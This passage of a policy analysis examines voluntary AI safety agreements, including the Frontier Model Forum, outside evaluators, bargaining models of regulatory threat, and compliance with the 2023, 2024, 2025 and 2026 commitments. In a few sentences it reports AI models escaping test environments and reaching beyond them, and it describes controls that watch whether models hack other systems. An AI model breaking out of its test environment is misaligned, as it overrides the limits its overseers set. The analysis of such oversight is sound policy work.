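The developers already have one joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. Meta and Amazon joined the following year. The forum's *Our purpose* describes it as a vehicle for discussion and action on safety across organisations.

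In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. The agreement makes it easier for a developer to warn its rivals, but no outsider checks whether a member has shared everything it should. An embedded evaluator might discover an incident that the company had kept quiet, but the Forum would learn about it only if the company or another member that had noticed it chose to report it.

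Members of the Forum have more reason to share information about outside threats than about their own failures. If attackers find a way around one member's safeguards, that member loses little by warning another and may get a useful warning in return. But if its own agents escape from a test, reporting the escape means admitting a failure to a competitor. The Forum's agreement is therefore likely to work best against outside threats. The developers have reportedly cooperated in a similar way against Chinese companies that copy their models.

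The Forum may have a better way to pay evaluators. It launched an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, with money from its founding members and several philanthropic donors, according to Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site. The fund supports independent research, including work on standard tests by third parties. An evaluator paid from a common fund depends less on the company it is examining. But the fund is small compared with what some companies plan to spend on AI safety. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of about $10 million every 18 days.

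### Could any of these bodies rule on a dispute?

None of the AI bodies has a known power to decide a dispute between two developers. The table compares them with FINRA.

| | METR at Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA, as planned | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds facts | Yes, with some areas off limits | Only what members share | Undecided | Yes |
| Sets standards | Proposes methods | Non-binding guidance | Yes | Yes |
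| Decides disputes | No | No known role | Not a reported function | Yes |
| Punishes breaches | Only through publicity | No known role | Powers not set out | Fines, suspends and expels firms |
| Who pays | Donors | Members | Probably the industry | Member firms |
| Who could end its role | Anthropic | Its members | Probably its founders | The US government |

Developers could fill the gaps by contract. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic revived their draft agreement on testing each other's models, which banned keeping data, and Anthropic suspected that OpenAI had trained a model on Claude's answers. The contract could let a named evaluator search OpenAI's training data and make the evaluator's finding on that one question binding. A panel of arbitrators would then decide what the ban meant and how much OpenAI owed. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the Bangladesh cases, shows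 that such a panel doesn't need its own experts on the industry's safety problems if someone else can establish the facts.

METR's current role would not be enough to judge a complaint about copied answers. It assesses risks, incidents and safety practices, and such a complaint is mainly commercial. METR might also decline the work. Employees who talk freely to a safety evaluator would be more careful if what they said could lead to their company paying a competitor.

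The same evaluator would probably make a poor mediator. In Hörner and colleagues' model, mediation works only if the mediator keeps secret what each side reveals. METR insists on publishing, so a developer would hesitate to tell METR how badly it needed a deal. A and B would do better to have different people evaluate and mediate.

An evaluator could sometimes be slow to report a breach and still deter cheating. In the earlier example based on Fearon's model, if 100 in a year is worth 75 today, neither developer cheats on a lasting deal as long as the other would learn of a breach within 2.4 years. A yearly inspection would be enough if the inspector could tell the other developer. But an inspector who reported a year after a six-month stop began would be too late to save it.

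For a short deal, the developers could pay deposits to a neutral bank. Suppose secret training during the six months would be worth 10 to A, and an evaluator has a one-in-two chance of discovering it. A would then expect to lose half its deposit by cheating, so the deposit has to be more than 20 to deter it. If the evaluator had only a one-in-five chance, the deposit would have to be more than 50. Better access for evaluators can therefore reduce the deposit needed by making discovery more likely.

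Deposits would suit a testing contract better than they would suit an agreement to pause training. If one developer broke the pause, a court might treat its deposit as part of an illegal agreement to limit output and refuse to let the other developer collect it.

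## What have agreements made under government pressure achieved?

No outside evaluator or industry body can make a frontier developer sign anything. A government can threaten to legislate, so a developer that turns down a voluntary agreement may face a law instead of carrying on as before. Governments obtained four sets of promises from AI developers between 2023 and 2026. A law was already in force in one case, and the threat of legislation was weaker in the others.

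### How a threat of regulation works

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator that asks a polluting company to clean up voluntarily. If the talks fail, the legislature may pass a law imposing a requirement, and both sides know the probability that it will. The company accepts any target that costs it no more than it would expect to pay if the talks failed, and the regulator accepts any target that does at least as much good as it would expect if they failed.

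Suppose a government wants outsiders to test each new AI model. Each day of testing is worth 4 to the public, and *q* days cost the developer *q*²/10, so each further day costs more than the last. Benefit minus cost is greatest at 20 days, when the benefit is 80 and the cost is 40. If there is a one in four chance of a law requiring 20 days, refusing a voluntary agreement costs the developer 10 on average. Ten days of voluntary testing also cost 10, so the developer will accept at most ten days. The government expects a net gain of 10 from the possible law, and about 2.7 days of voluntary testing would give it the same net gain.

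| Chance of a 20-day law | Days if the developer has all the bargaining power | Days under Nash's solution | Days if the government has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.7 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 5.9 | 10 | 14.1 |
| 75% | 10 | 13.5 | 17.3 |

A more likely law leads to more testing in every column. But ten days of testing could result from a weak threat and a strong negotiator, or from a stronger threat and a weaker negotiator, so the terms of an agreement alone can't show how seriously the developer took the threat.

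*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, working paper, 1997) showed that with a single company, some agreement is always better for both sides than leaving the matter to the legislature. When there are several companies, free-riding can prevent an agreement. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) found that a threatened tax still gives some companies a reason to join while others stay out. Those that join are much like the three developers that pause in the earlier example.

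A company can also weaken the threat of a law by acting before the talks begin. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), the government puts less effort into getting a law passed when the company has already solved part of the problem. Suppose the effort needed to pass a law with probability *p* is 40*p*². If the developer does no testing, the government aims for a 50 per cent chance of passing the law. If the developer first adopts five days of testing on its own, the law would add less, so the government aims for only 28 per cent. The most testing the developer would then accept falls from about 14 days to about 11, including the five.

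Voluntary steps can therefore leave the public with less testing than it would otherwise have got, but only if the government bargains well enough to get close to the developer's limit. If the developer had all the bargaining power, acting first would increase the number of testing days. Fleckinger and Glachant also found that the harm disappears if the regulator's effort improves the law's design instead of making the law more likely to pass.

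These models assume that companies keep their promises, but the threat of a law can fade after they sign. A developer that agreed to ten days when the chance of a law was 50 per cent pays 10 to avoid an expected cost of 20. If the chance later drops to 10 per cent, the expected cost falls to 4, and the developer would save 6 by breaking its promise, unless customers or the press punished it.

### The White House commitments of 2023

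In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and Cohere, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. When it announced the first commitments, the Biden administration said it was also preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. It issued the order in October 2023 and required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests, so signing did not spare the companies from regulation.

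The companies promised to test their models, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who found flaws, and label AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to publish reports on their models, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. The agreement contained no penalties, and nobody was assigned to check compliance. The first version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

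*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent.

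Scores varied just as much between promises:

| Promise | Companies that published evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

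Every company earned the point for joining a forum (second row) because it belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. But Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used the consortium to share non-public information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing such information, because they had signed agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

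The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17 per cent for this commitment in their abstract but 22.9 per cent in their results section. The lower figure must be right if, as they also report, eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7 per cent.

A score of zero means that a company published no adequate evidence, which doesn't prove that it broke its promise. A developer might protect its weights well and keep quiet about it, because describing the defences could help a thief. The evidence was also hard to judge. Two researchers scored the companies independently and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

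The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for the other companies. The Forum has published guidance that may have helped its members. But its members are also large AI developers, and some of the commitments made little sense for companies that mostly don't train their own models.

The study could not show how much the commitments changed what companies did. Companies would probably have advertised what their models can do anyway, because they have good commercial reasons to. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments on what they had done differently as a result.

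### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. Another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, did not sign. The threat of regulation behind the agreement was weak, since Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had said the previous autumn that his government would not rush to regulate.

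Even so, each company promised to define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. This sounds stricter than anything in the White House text, but it is easier to accept than it seems because each company sets its own level and judges its own models.

The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR later found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published one. xAI had only a draft ready by the summit. It planned to publish a revised version within three months but took about six.

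Twelve companies kept the promise to publish a framework, but a developer can relax its framework later, as Anthropic did in 2026. The count therefore doesn't show how many companies would hold back a dangerous model.

### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union had already passed the AI Act when it asked developers to sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Act's duties for such models took effect in August 2025. The code, published that July, offers developers one way to show that they comply. A developer that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way.

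A developer can therefore comply with the Act either by signing the code or by demonstrating compliance separately. If signing would cost 12 units and a separate demonstration would cost 15, the developer would sign. But if it thinks one chapter of the code goes further than the Act and raises the cost of signing to 17, it would refuse or ask to sign only the other chapters.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest, particularly the copyright terms.

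There is little public evidence on whether signatories are complying with the code. The European Commission said that in the first year it would not treat signatories as having broken the code if they had not fully implemented it. From August 2026, the Commission can fine developers under the Act up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The safety chapter requires signatories to send detailed reports to the Commission's AI Office, but the public sees at most a summary. Outsiders therefore can't score the companies as Wang and colleagues did, though the regulator may know which ones are keeping the code.

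### Government access to unreleased models

A government can more easily check a promise of access, because it knows whether it has received the model. But in Britain, people disagreed about what the developers had promised. In June 2023, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, governments and companies agreed that both had a role in testing new models before and after release. Sunak presented this as a landmark agreement.

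In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not let Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) test their newest models before release. Google DeepMind had come closest to doing so. Critics considered this a broken promise. Developers could dispute that, because the summit's statement did not commit any named company to hand over a particular model by a particular date, and a developer could give "priority access" to a model already on sale. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release a nice idea that was very difficult to implement.

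The dispute returned in 2025, when Google told *Time* magazine that it had given the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model in March. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The Seoul text does not clearly require access before release. Under its terms, companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how, "if at all", governments take part.

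Britain still relies on agreements with individual developers. In May 2026, Microsoft announced an agreement with the institute on testing and evaluation, according to Fox Business's *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

The American terms are clearer. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government test models before release and study them afterwards. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests may take place in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models still unreleased. The announcement did not mention a minimum testing period or any power to stop a release.

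Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements. A day before the announcement, there were reports that the Trump administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. Such a threat could have encouraged the companies to sign, but they had probably been negotiating for longer than a day.

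The administration then chose a voluntary system. An executive order in June created a 30-day window in which security agencies could examine the models with the strongest cyber capabilities. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Thirty days would still be a large improvement on the week or less that testers have sometimes had.

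Officials finished the detailed framework by 1 August but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed the industry that month, according to unnamed people cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still secret in September. A smaller developer left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. The public also cannot tell whether a developer that has joined is keeping its commitments.

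### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign, though they may not have been invited.

The accord commits each company to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including whether it hacks into other systems
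2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them too
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that the accord sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise it and does not require companies to publish the audits. It also does not specify who counts as an independent auditor or what the auditor must test.

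The accord had little threat behind it. Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. His administration had also tried to weaken the threat of state regulation. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and states with "onerous" laws risked losing some federal funding, according to *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2025). The companies had other reasons to sign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments.

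The accord asks for much less than some of its signatories had proposed earlier that month:

| Proposal in September | Who supported it | What the accord contains |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Amodei and Altman | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
| Slower development | Amodei and Altman | Nothing |
| Tests of rivals' models before release | Musk | Nothing |
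| Reports of serious incidents to the government | Altman | Reports to the company's own board committee |
| An industry standards body | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Regular meetings to set standards and best practices |

*A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) offers one explanation. When a regulator negotiates with several companies, the one most opposed to controls essentially determines the outcome. Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed a federal regulator, may have had that influence here. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg welcomed the accord as "a significant positive step" (post reproduced in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). But Trump's own views also favored a modest accord, so the text might have been just as modest without Meta and Nvidia.

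Under the accord, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also promised outside audits, which Anthropic and OpenAI could not have secured on their own. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

The original text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies made a weaker promise about board review, saying they "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

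In early December it was too soon to measure compliance, because none of the deadlines had passed. When they do, it should be easy to find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but harder to find out whether the auditor can see enough to find a problem. Each company chooses its auditor and writes its own minimum standards. Anthropic had given outside evaluators access before the deadlines were set, so it may have to change little to meet the first one.

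The task force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is another source of pressure. Trump announced the task force on 4 October and gave it 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due around 1 February. If a company missed the January deadline, the task force would have a reason to recommend a law. Companies would worry more about this if they thought Trump would support one.

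### Which promises did developers keep?

| Agreement | Threat | Deadlines | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | An executive order and possible legislation | None | Average score of 53% |
| Seoul, 2024 | Weak | February 2025 for safety frameworks | 12 of 20 published one |
| EU code, 2025 | A law with fines from August 2026 | Set by the Act and the code | No public score |
| White House, 2026 | Weak | December 2026 and January 2027 | Too early to tell |

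The first two compliance figures measure different things, so they don't show that Seoul's weaker threat worked better. Comparing promises within the same agreement is more useful. All the White House commitments of 2023 had the same threat behind them, yet the number of companies with evidence of compliance ranged from none to all 16, depending on the promise. Something other than the strength of the threat must explain those differences.

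Cost explains some of these differences. Reporting what a model can do is cheap and helps to sell it, while securing model weights is expensive and slows the company's researchers. But offering outsiders a reward for finding flaws is also fairly cheap, and companies averaged only 34 per cent on that commitment, with half scoring zero. The reward may be small, but the flaws outsiders report can be embarrassing and expensive to fix.

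Companies will do some technical work if they know exactly what to do, as their labelling of AI-generated sound and images shows. The eight companies with products that generate sound or images scored an average of 84 per cent on labelling. Six of the eight helped to run an industry coalition that had written a common technical standard. Companies had no such standard for how to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and only two earned the point for doing so. The dispute over British access had a similar cause, since "early or priority access" could mean several things.

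However, precise terms don't guarantee compliance. The Seoul commitments gave a clear date for publishing a safety framework, but eight of the 20 companies were still missing from METR's count. A precise term may also be easy to meet without achieving its purpose. For example, companies earned a point for joining a forum whether or not they shared anything there.

Companies seem to keep promises best when the public can check them, but the difference is smaller than the evidence suggests. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, so they could not distinguish a promise kept in secret from a broken one. Access for government testers is a fairer test, because the government can see whether a developer has complied even if the public can't. In Britain, most developers still did not give early access in the first year. The government's testing institute could not require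 it, and the government had said it would not rush to legislate.

The strength of the threat is the hardest factor to judge because it also affects which promises companies make. Segerson's *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* reports that some scholars think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong regulatory threat. The EU code partly fits this view because developers accepted more detailed duties under it than in the other three agreements, but the code's record doesn't yet show that they carry those duties out.

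A better test would track compliance with the same promises as the threat changed. Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025 but left the 2023 commitments in place. Wang and colleagues' scores stop three weeks before the revocation. Researchers could score the same companies on the same 30 indicators again to see whether compliance fell afterward. They would have to allow for other changes, such as the European law and the incidents of 2026, which gave the companies new reasons to keep their promises.
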